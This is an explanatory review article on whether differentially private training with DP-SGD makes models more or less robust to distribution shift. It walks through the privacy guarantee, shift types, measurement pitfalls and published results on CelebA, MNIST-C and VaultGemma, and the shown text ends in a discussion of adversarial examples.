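# Does differentially private training make models more robust to distribution shift?

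## Private training and distribution shift

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any single record in a dataset can affect the result of a computation. Engineers apply it when they train models on sensitive data, such as medical images or private messages, so that someone who has the finished model cannot tell with confidence whether a given person's record was in the training set. Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data unlike its training data, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images, and it usually lowers the model's accuracy. The question is whether training with DP makes that drop smaller.

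Differentially private training could plausibly make a model more or less robust to distribution shift. It limits how much any one example can influence the model, so the model has to rely on patterns that many examples share, and those patterns may be more likely to hold when the data changes. But rare examples often help a model handle unusual data, and private training weakens their influence. Some published studies find that private training improves robustness, some find that it reduces it, and others find no difference.

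Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure robustness. Private training usually lowers accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, and a model that starts with lower accuracy has less of it to lose. One researcher could correctly report that a private model's accuracy drops less under shift than a non-private model's, while another correctly reports that the same private model is less accurate on the shifted data.

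In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove that a privately trained model behaves similarly, on average, on its training data and on fresh data from the same distribution. This holds for any bounded statistic, not only the loss, a property called distributional generalisation. The proof does not cover data from a different distribution. They also recount an earlier finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that, on a dataset of celebrity faces, private training cut accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

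### The guarantee

The definition in common use appears in Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Take a randomised training procedure $M$ and two datasets $d$ and $d'$, identical except that one example is present in one and absent from the other. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

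$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

An outcome here is a trained model, with all its parameters. Because the two datasets are interchangeable, neither adding nor removing the example can make an outcome much more likely. The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The parameter δ allows a small probability that the plain ε limit fails; Abadi and colleagues want it below one divided by the number of training examples. Some definitions have the two datasets differ by replacing an example instead of removing one, which is a stricter test, so budgets under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

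At ε = 1 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. Suppose that 1% of training runs without a certain patient's scan would produce a model with some property. Including the scan can raise that to at most about 2.7%, ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, so the 1% could rise to nearly 100%, and even a one-in-10,000 outcome could rise to about 30%. If an attacker starts at even odds on whether the scan was in the training set, seeing the model can make him at most 73% confident at ε = 1 and 99.97% confident at ε = 8. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be far lower, but ε = 8 is a weak formal guarantee. It is still within the normal range. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8.

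### One step of DP-SGD

Standard training (ERM, for empirical risk minimisation) looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small. It usually does so by stochastic gradient descent: take a random batch of examples, compute the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and move the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, the usual private method, changes what happens between computing the gradient and moving. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, one step goes like this:

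1. Put each of the $N$ training examples into the batch independently with probability $L/N$, so that the expected batch size is $L$.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length at most $C$, by replacing $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$. Short gradients stay as they are, and long ones keep their direction but shrink to length $C$.
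4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
5. Divide by $L$ to get an average, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Here is a step with invented numbers for a two-parameter model, using $C = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$, an expected batch size of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
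|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, −0.2). If the noise is (0.3, −0.4), the noisy sum is (1.5, −0.6), the average is (0.5, −0.2), and the parameters move by (−0.05, +0.02). Standard training would have averaged the raw gradients to (1.2, 0.67) and moved the parameters by (−0.12, −0.067). The second parameter moves in the opposite direction under private training because of clipping, which made the second coordinate of the sum negative before any noise was added. Example 1 had dominated the raw average because its gradient was so long, and clipping removed that dominance.

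Clipping and noise together make the training private. Removing any one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most $C$, and noise on the scale of $C$ makes a change of that size hard to detect. Private training uses very large batches because the noise in the sum does not grow with the batch, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average gradient.

Each training step causes a small privacy loss. A procedure called the privacy accountant adds up the losses and converts the total into one pair (ε, δ) for the whole run. A tighter accountant lowers the ε that the trainers can claim without changing the model. For 10,000 steps at σ = 4, with 1% of the data per step and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives ε ≈ 1.26, while an older composition theorem gives about 9.34.

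In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual privacy analysis covers the noisy sum but omits the division by batch size in step 5. If the divisor depends on how many examples the dataset or the batch contains, the output reveals some extra information about whose data was used, and the true guarantee can be weaker than the stated one. Their audits of four implementations found leakage above the usual bound, though on small datasets. This matters only indirectly for questions about shift, because the trained model is the same whatever its ε, and tuning matters more. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate, batch size and activation function as settings to which DP-SGD is highly sensitive, so a badly tuned private model can look fragile, or deceptively stable, for reasons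 unrelated to privacy.

### Three kinds of shift

*Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of the correct label $y$ given the input $x$, stays fixed. For example, a hospital's new scanner might produce darker images, but the same signs in the lung still indicate the same disease.

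In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, a disease might become three times as common in winter, while a typical case looks the same as it does in July.

In a subpopulation shift, each group's share of the data changes but the distribution within each group stays the same. Kulynych and colleagues write the data distribution as a mixture $\sum_i q_i D_i$, where $D_i$ is the distribution within group $i$ and $q_i$ is that group's share, so only the $q_i$ change. Their example is CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, on which blond men are the group with the lowest accuracy. A test set with a much larger share of blond men than the training set would be a subpopulation shift. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy when all the weight is on the group for which the model is least accurate.

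Real distribution shifts rarely involve only one change. A new hospital may have a different scanner, disease rates and patients all at once, and a result on one kind of shift may not hold for another.

### Four ways to score a model

Studies of private training under shift draw on three accuracies: on the training examples, on fresh data from the training distribution, and on the shifted data. The last of these, with nothing subtracted, is the shifted accuracy. The differences between them give three gaps:

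- train-test gap = training accuracy − accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution
- shift gap = accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution − shifted accuracy
- total gap = training accuracy − shifted accuracy

The total gap is the sum of the other two. Some invented figures, in percent, show how easily the measures come apart.

| | Standard model | Private model A | Private model B |
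|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Accuracy on fresh data | 90 | 70 | 71 |
| Shifted accuracy | 75 | 60 | 54 |
| Train-test gap | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Shift gap | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| Total gap | 25 | 12 | 18 |

Every gap is smaller for private model A than for the standard model, but A makes 15 more errors per 100 shifted cases, so the standard model is the better choice for the shifted data. Private model B has a smaller total gap than the standard model only because it hardly overfits; the part of its gap that comes from the shift is larger. Reporting only total gaps would therefore make B look more robust to the shift than the standard model.

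A small accuracy gap is weak evidence of robustness unless the accuracy itself is also reported. For example, a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes scores about 10% on any dataset, so it has no gap between datasets. One remedy is to check for effective robustness, meaning shifted accuracy higher than the model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) bounds the error of standard training on shifted data by a sum of three terms. The first grows with the distance between the training and shifted distributions, the second is the difference between the lowest losses achievable on each, and the third is a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows. Only the statistical error comes from having a finite sample. Reducing overfitting could shrink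 that term but has no obvious effect on the other two, so any claim that private training helps with the shift itself needs a further mechanism.

Private training could affect robustness to distribution shift through three mechanisms. Clipping limits the influence of examples with large gradients, which could stop a model from relying on quirks of the training set or from learning its rare groups. Noise perturbs the parameters at every step, which could keep training away from solutions that depend on fine detail. Researchers can test this effect separately with noise-only training, which adds gradient noise without clipping and so carries no privacy guarantee. Reduced memorisation makes the model's output on an example depend less on whether that example was in the training set, which could push the model towards regularities that still hold after a shift.

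### What private training costs in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent private language model is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released with open weights in September 2025. All of its pre-training used DP-SGD, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (VaultGemma Team, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), not a person or a document. Each of the 100,000 updates averaged over about 518,000 sequences.

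Private training causes a large loss of accuracy, though the size of the loss varies by benchmark. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, VaultGemma scores 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0 for GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scores 39.1, compared with 61.0 for Gemma 3 and 47.9 for GPT-2. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, VaultGemma scores only about three points below Gemma 3. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, describe its overall usefulness as comparable to that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

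They also explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over invented facts, fixed the clipping norm at 1 and varied the noise. With no noise, the pre-trained model could recall facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency, but more noise clearly made facts harder to learn.

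Ramesh and colleagues also had VaultGemma write encyclopaedia articles and used an automatic checker to assess the individual claims. On science topics, the checker rated 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims as supported, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, even though it was trained before the reference articles existed. Different training data could explain part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture, scored 50.3% but has about twice as many parameters, so no available baseline perfectly isolates the effect of private training.

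Private training did reduce how much Google's model reproduced its training text. The VaultGemma Team prompted the model with the openings of about a million training samples and detected no verbatim or near-verbatim continuations, while every non-private Gemma model produced some. Reproducing training text is narrower than memorisation in the sense above, since a classifier can depend on a training example without being able to reproduce it.

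In image classification, the accuracy lost to private training depends heavily on whether the model starts from public data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) cites 56.4% accuracy for a network trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 1. The same architecture exceeds 95% without privacy. Later private methods that also use no public images do better than 56.4%. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% at the same ε for a similar network that was first trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and then trained privately on CIFAR-10.

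Private training works less well on medical images, probably because they look so little like the public photographs. Mokhtari and colleagues measured AUC on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays. AUC is the percent chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model on CheXpert | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
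| Wide-ResNet, pre-trained on ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Fixed wavelet features with a small network | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Best published results they list | 86.3 | 89.2 | 93.7 |

The wavelet model loses only 2.5 points at ε = 1, but it was weak to begin with, and a small loss is again hard to interpret without knowing how well the model performs overall. Mokhtari and colleagues had to stop their non-private runs early to avoid overfitting but saw no overfitting in the private runs, and less overfitting produces a smaller train-test gap.

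Speed is less of an obstacle to private training than it used to be. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes a software library for private training, found that private training of some models ran nearly as fast as standard training on a single graphics card, although the overhead varied a lot between architectures. The huge batches used in private training are a bigger computational burden.

Public pre-training recovers much of the accuracy lost to private training, but it also complicates any test of robustness. A network pre-trained on a million public photographs may perform well on shifted images because of those photographs. A difference in robustness between a private model and a standard one is evidence about the effect of private training only if both had the same pre-training.

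## The case that private training helps under shift

The most direct claim comes from *Improving Robustness to Distribution Shift with Methods from Differential Privacy* (Hulkund, 2022), a poster at a Women in Machine Learning workshop. It compared privately trained models with standard ones under covariate and label shifts of varying severity. The private models consistently had a smaller generalisation gap, and under label shift they also performed better in absolute terms.

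The label-shift result is the stronger one because it concerns accuracy on shifted data, not just a gap. In the abstract, Hulkund does not claim the same for covariate shift. She also gives no figures, datasets or privacy budgets there, and does not define the gap. The definition matters because less overfitting could account for the whole improvement in the total gap, while an improvement in the shift gap would be a finding about the shift itself.

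Kulynych and colleagues make a fuller argument, which starts from a failure of standard training. Suppose an engineer knows that some group is rare in the training data but will be common in use. The textbook remedy is to reweight the data, either by drawing examples from the rare group more often (importance sampling) or by multiplying their loss by a larger factor (importance weighting). This works for small models, but a large neural network can fit nearly every training example whatever the weights. It then scores almost perfectly on the rare group's training examples but still fails on new members of the group.

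Private training keeps a model's behaviour on fresh data close to its behaviour on training data, so an engineer who raises the rare group's accuracy in training should see most of that improvement on fresh data too. In the workshop version of their paper, Kulynych and colleagues describe this as reducing a generalisation problem to an optimisation problem.

The argument applies most naturally to subpopulation shift. If a model has accuracy $a_i$ on group $i$, and the groups have shares $q'_i$ in the new data, then its accuracy there is

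$$\sum_i q'_i a_i \ge \min_i a_i.$$

Worst-group accuracy is therefore a floor under the model's accuracy in any subpopulation shift among those groups.

### Reweighting with and without privacy

In the main test, models predicted whether celebrities in CelebA photographs had blond hair. The training set has 162,770 photographs, of which only 1,387 show blond men. Every model started from the same network, pre-trained on ImageNet, so a difference in pre-training cannot explain the results.

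Kulynych and colleagues first varied ε and found that the train-test gap in worst-group accuracy shrank as privacy became stricter. In a separate comparison without other regularisation, they reported each group's accuracy after 50 passes over the data. The table below gives their figures for blond men. The last three columns come from weighting their test accuracies for the four groups (blond and non-blond, men and women) to simulate different populations. All figures are percentages, and the calculated ones are approximate because the published accuracies are rounded.

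| Training method | Blond men, training | Blond men, test | Original test mix | Half blond | Four equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99 | 42 | 96 | 88 | 80 |
| Standard, importance sampling | 100 | 38 | 95 | 89 | 79 |
| Standard, importance weighting | 99 | 49 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| DP-SGD | 41 | 29 | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| DP-SGD, importance sampling | 96 | 85 | 91 | 91 | 90 |

Private training alone cut the train-test gap for blond men from 57 points to 12, but only because training accuracy fell even more than test accuracy, which dropped from 42% to 29%. Importance sampling alone did not help either, but combining the two raised test accuracy to 85%. Although the test set has only 180 blond men, the combined method classified about 77 more of them correctly than standard training did, far too many to be chance.

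The combination lowers accuracy by about 4 points on the original mix of faces but raises it by about 10 points on the shifted mix, where the four groups are equally common.

The "half blond" column simulates a label shift in which the share of blond people rises from 13% to 50%, while the mix of men and women within each hair colour stays the same. DP-SGD alone does about 3 points worse than standard training under this shift, the opposite of Hulkund's result. It would do slightly better than standard training if blond people became rarer, because it is slightly more accurate on people who aren't blond. These results come from one dataset, and Hulkund may have tested quite different shifts.

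In the same simulation, the private model looks more robust than the standard model if the drop in accuracy is measured from training accuracy (the total gap), but less robust if it is measured from accuracy on fresh data (the shift gap). Under the label shift, the private model loses about 10 points by either measure, while the standard model loses about 12 points by the total gap and about 8 by the shift gap.

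### Why small groups break the method

Importance sampling uses up the privacy budget faster. In the private version, an example from group $g$ enters each batch with probability

$$p(z) = \frac{\bar p}{m\, q_g},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average sampling probability, $m$ is the number of groups and $q_g$ is the group's share of the training data. The average batch size stays the same, but each blond man in CelebA enters batches about 29 times as often as the average example. The more often an example enters a batch, the more chances the training run has to reveal it. The privacy guarantee has to hold for everyone, so the accountant must use the highest sampling probability in the dataset. At small budgets, the privacy loss per step grows roughly in proportion to that probability.

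On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, adding importance sampling to DP-SGD reduced the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy by 40 to 60 points, while lowering overall accuracy by only about 8 points.

iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, was much harder. Its 550,000 training images fall into 13 groups, such as birds and fungi, and the smallest group, protozoa, has 309 images. The formula gives each protozoan about 137 times the average sampling probability. Staying within the same ε then takes far more noise, which damages the model for every group. Importance sampling still narrowed the differences between groups, but overall accuracy fell sharply.

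Reweighting also helps little when the groups are of similar size. In UTKFace, a set of face photographs grouped by gender and race, the largest group has only about seven times as many examples as the smallest, and disparity was similar with and without importance sampling.

Kulynych and colleagues also tested a strict privacy budget, ε ≈ 0.7, on census records. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and each group was a combination of sex and income class.

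| Method | Largest accuracy difference between groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.0 | 83.6 |
| DP-SGD | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| DP-SGD with group-specific clipping | 65.7 | 83.2 |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 24.6 | 76.6 |

Private training with importance sampling gave far more even results across the groups than standard training did, but overall accuracy was 7 points lower. The comparison does not include standard training with importance sampling. The model was a logistic regression, which is usually too simple to fit every training example, so importance sampling might well have worked without privacy.

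### Ordinary regularisation as a rival

Standard reweighting failed on CelebA when nothing stopped the network from fitting every example. Engineers can already limit this overfitting with methods such as ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the data too closely. Kulynych and colleagues found that both also narrow the train-test gap in worst-group accuracy. A fair test would therefore compare private reweighting with standard reweighting that uses these methods.

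That comparison covered five datasets. The two new ones were CivilComments, where the model labels online comments as toxic or not, and MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each method below, the settings and stopping point were chosen using a validation set. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains directly on the worst group's loss.

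| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ2 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 41.8 | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| Importance sampling, ℓ2 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
| Importance weighting, ℓ2 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO, ℓ2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| DP-SGD, importance sampling | 86.0 | 82.5 | 51.4 | 70.4 | 72.3 |

DP-SGD with importance sampling did better than ordinary importance sampling on three datasets and worse on two. The private method had the best score in the table only on CivilComments. On CelebA, importance weighting with ℓ2 regularisation reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy, so a high score did not require privacy. On UTKFace, the private method did worse than standard training without reweighting.

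Some of these differences are small. The 3.6-point lead over importance sampling on CelebA amounts to six or seven of the 180 blond men in the test set. Kulynych and colleagues averaged the CelebA results over three random splits of the data, but they caution against trusting the exact ranking of methods because validation and test accuracy differed by up to 5% in their experiments.

A bigger problem is that some of the models labelled private had almost no privacy. For CivilComments and MNLI, Kulynych and colleagues chose the noise level σ from 0.01 and 0.001. At σ = 0.01, a single example can move the sum of clipped gradients by 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise hides practically nothing. The good results on those two datasets are evidence for clipping and importance sampling with very little noise, not evidence that a model with a meaningful privacy guarantee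 would do as well. The researchers did not need privacy in this experiment and were using DP-SGD as a tool for robustness.

The weak noise also makes the iNaturalist result harder to explain. The largest σ tried there was 0.0001, so the extra noise that small groups require at a fixed privacy budget probably did not cause the drop to 51.4%. Clipping could have caused it, and so could batch size, since the private runs averaged about 55 images per step, compared with 256 for the others.

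### Group distributionally robust optimisation

A small group has little effect on the average loss that standard training minimises. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. Suppose that one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%. A model with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on them has an average loss of 0.14, while a model with losses of 0.3 and 0.4 has an average of 0.305. Standard training prefers the model with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, and group DRO prefers the other.

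*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) links group DRO to distribution shift by showing that minimising the worst group's loss is equivalent to minimising the highest loss over all mixtures of the groups. For a fixed model, the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group. Group DRO therefore prepares a model for the most damaging subpopulation shift among the groups in its training data. It requires group labels for the training examples, but not for the examples the model is later used on.

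Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, trained models with standard training and with group DRO, each without privacy and at ε of roughly 10, 5 and 1. They used five datasets covering four tasks:

- hair colour in CelebA
- the topic of blog posts, with groups defined by the author's age and gender
- stock volatility, predicted from audio recordings of companies' earnings calls
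- the sentiment of Trustpilot reviews, with separate UK and US datasets

They measure disparity as the difference in score between the best-served and worst-served groups. The scores are accuracy for CelebA, mean squared error for volatility (lower is better), and F1 for the text tasks. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and its maximum is 1.

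| Dataset | Training | Score, no privacy | Score, ε ≈ 1 | Disparity, no privacy | Disparity, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard | 0.954 | 0.932 | 0.556 | 0.770 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.514 | 0.056 |
| Blogs | Standard | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.108 | 0.136 |
| Blogs | Group DRO | 0.692 | 0.630 | 0.078 | 0.077 |
| Volatility (error) | Standard | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.302 | 0.573 |
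| Volatility (error) | Group DRO | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.221 | 0.421 |
| Trustpilot UK | Standard | 0.933 | 0.889 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| Trustpilot UK | Group DRO | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Trustpilot US | Standard | 0.894 | 0.666 | 0.055 | 0.109 |
| Trustpilot US | Group DRO | 0.899 | 0.342 | 0.036 | 0.021 |

Hansen and colleagues report as their main finding that, at ε ≈ 1, privacy narrowed the disparity on four of the five datasets under group DRO. Under standard training, it widened the disparity on all five.

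The CelebA result is strong because the worst-served group's accuracy rose, so the narrower disparity doesn't just reflect a decline in the best-served group. Without privacy, group DRO had a disparity of 0.514. Since no group can exceed 100% accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was at most 48.6%. With privacy, overall accuracy was 87.3%. The best-served group must have been at least that accurate, so the worst-served group reached at least 81.7%. Most of the improvement had already appeared at ε = 9.5, where the disparity was 0.039.

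The other three improvements are much weaker. Disparity fell from 0.078 to 0.077 on blogs and from 0.030 to 0.025 on UK reviews, and both changes are smaller than the variation between training runs. On US reviews, the private group DRO model's disparity is small because it performs badly on every group. Its F1 fell to 0.342, which is lower than coin-flipping would score on an evenly split test set. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2024), the conference version of the study, also shows that the researchers had trimmed the Trustpilot training groups to nearly equal sizes, which left little size imbalance for group DRO to correct.

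The volatility task is the exception, since privacy widened the disparity there under group DRO too. It was the only task without public pre-training and the only one that involved predicting a number. Its training set was also very small, with 333 men and 42 women. Any of these could explain the difference.

Hansen and colleagues attribute the results to two opposing effects. Private training hurts minority groups, but its noise also acts as a regulariser, which group DRO needs. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that group DRO worked well only with strong ℓ2 regularisation or early stopping. Hansen and colleagues used little other regularisation, so DP-SGD may have supplied the regularisation that group DRO needed. That would also explain why private group DRO on CelebA came close to the 84.5% that Kulynych and colleagues got from group DRO with ℓ2 regularisation and no privacy.

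DP-SGD can harm minority groups even though it adds the same noise to the whole batch, because a small group contributes less gradient relative to that noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu, 2026) derives a similar imbalance mathematically for a simple network, where groups whose features are weak relative to the noise are harmed more.

### Gains without reweighting

*LLM-CEG* (2026) found a benefit from private training alone. It fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a small language model, on 300 short sentences from patient records and then tested it on general text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 179.9 for the standard model and between 119 and 122 for three private models.

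*LLM-CEG* attributes this result to the standard model overfitting the narrow set of medical sentences and losing some of its general language ability, while DP noise kept the private models from doing the same. But general text is much closer than the medical sentences to what DistilGPT-2 had learned before fine-tuning. The private models may have done well mainly because fine-tuning changed them less, in which case a lower learning rate or fewer training steps could give the same benefit. The result supports private fine-tuning as a way to preserve existing abilities, but it is weaker evidence that private training helps a model cope with data unlike anything it has seen.

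A theoretical argument also connects robustness with privacy. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (2021) cites work showing that, under certain conditions, models that learn stable features are more differentially private. Stable features are patterns that hold across all the settings in the training data, such as a sign of disease that looks the same in every hospital. A model that relies on such patterns plausibly depends less on any one example. But a more private model has not necessarily learned stable features, since it can also be private because it has learned very little.

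All the positive results except Hulkund's poster and the DistilGPT-2 experiment combine private training with a method that gives rare groups more weight. On CelebA, where the gains are largest, private training without reweighting hurt the worst-served group in both studies. Reweighting also requires group labels and at least some training examples from every group that matters. The evidence that private training helps is therefore strongest for changes in the mix of known groups, and it does not extend to a new hospital whose scanner and patients are missing from the training data.

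## The case that private training makes models more fragile

Blur, fog and extra brightness change how a picture looks without changing what it shows, so these corruptions are a form of covariate shift. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) compared a private model with a standard one on corrupted images and found that the private model lost far more accuracy.

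### Corrupted digits

The experiment compared two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and the other used DP-SGD with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gives ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Both trained for 50 passes over the data with the same learning rate and batch size. The test set was MNIST-C, which applies 31 corruptions to the MNIST test digits. The table gives the averages and selected individual results, in percent.

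| Test images | Standard | DP-SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.14 | 96.53 | 2.61 |
| Average of all 31 corruptions | 90.72 | 74.73 | 15.99 |
| Brightness | 96.71 | 27.62 | 69.09 |
| Fog | 91.59 | 27.02 | 64.57 |
| Frost | 94.05 | 30.58 | 63.47 |
| Snow | 96.33 | 58.22 | 38.11 |
| Contrast | 95.57 | 71.66 | 23.91 |
| Rotation | 92.77 | 84.34 | 8.43 |
| Speckle noise | 98.33 | 95.57 | 2.76 |
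| JPEG compression | 99.09 | 96.52 | 2.57 |

The shift gap is 8.4 points for the standard model and 21.8 points for the private one. The private model lost more accuracy even though it started with less, so it does worse on both the shift gap and the shifted accuracy.

The three worst corruptions, brightness, fog and frost, look alike and account for about 40% of the total difference between the models. This may be because gradient noise leaves random weights on pixels that are black in every clean digit. The median difference across the 31 corruptions is only 6.7 points. On seven of them, including speckle noise and JPEG compression, the difference is within half a point of the difference on clean digits. Even without brightness, fog and frost, the shift gap would be about 17 points for the private model and 9 for the standard one.

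Tursynbek and colleagues also varied the noise level and the clipping norm.

| Private setting | Clean digits | Average corrupted | Shift gap | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.7, C = 1 | 97.22 | 77.42 | 19.80 | 36.43 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 96.53 | 74.73 | 21.80 | 27.62 |
| σ = 1.5, C = 1 | 96.34 | 73.52 | 22.82 | 23.50 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1.2 | 96.56 | 73.77 | 22.79 | 22.54 |

More noise made the private model more fragile. The last two settings have similar total noise, with σC equal to 1.50 and 1.56, and their shift gaps are almost equal. But cutting σ from 1.3 to 0.7 recovered less than 3 of the 16 points that separate the private model from the standard one on corrupted digits. The rest could come from clipping, the remaining noise, or a learning rate better suited to standard training. A run with clipping and no noise would help separate these explanations, but the MNIST-C results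 don't include one.

The 2.6-point difference in clean accuracy also makes the result harder to interpret. Because both models are close to 100% accurate, this difference means that the private model makes four times as many errors on clean digits (3.47% against 0.86%). On corrupted digits it makes 2.7 times as many. The private model may have learned the task less well, and a standard model that stopped training at 96.5% clean accuracy might also have done badly on foggy digits. Without such a model, the experiment can't measure effective robustness. The results also don't include variation between training runs, so the small differences between noise settings are less certain than the large difference between private and standard training.

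Tursynbek and colleagues had the same problem, more obviously, on CIFAR-10. They pre-trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, and then trained only the remaining layers on CIFAR-10. The standard model reached 81.3% accuracy on clean images and the private one 70.1%. Because of this 11.2-point gap, they judged that comparing the models' accuracy on corrupted images would be uninformative, and did not report it. Their direct evidence about corruptions therefore comes only from small greyscale images of digits.

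Tests of privately trained models on the larger corruption benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, are hard to find. These benchmarks apply blur, noise, weather effects and other changes to photographs at five levels of severity. Two papers use them to study other kinds of privacy. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) measures accuracy on ImageNet-C at several privacy budgets, but it applies DP to the updates a model makes as it adapts to the images it receives in use. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) uses four corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, but it adds privacy noise to the internal representation of each image. In both cases a drop in accuracy could come from privacy noise at test time, so neither paper shows whether private training makes a model fragile.

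### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a particular model misclassify it. Fog and blur, by contrast, aren't tailored to the model. A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to the other, and Tursynbek and colleagues note that even models that resist adversarial attacks lose accuracy on MNIST-C. Adversarial results are therefore indirect evidence about distribution shift, but researchers have varied the training settings more thoroughly in adversarial experiments.

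The simplest attack, FGSM, computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. In the MNIST experiment, FGSM widened the accuracy gap between the standard and private models from 2.6 points to as much as 15.4. PGD takes many small steps instead of one. When it could change each pixel by at most a tenth of its range, the standard model had 80.4% accuracy and the private model had 60.9%.

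Tursynbek and colleagues then varied clipping and noise under the FGSM attack. Raising σ made the private model less robust. Raising C did the same at first, which makes sense because the noise grows with C. When they held the noise fixed and changed only the clipping threshold, tighter clipping made the model less robust. This doesn't fully isolate clipping, because shortening the gradients without reducing the noise also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio.

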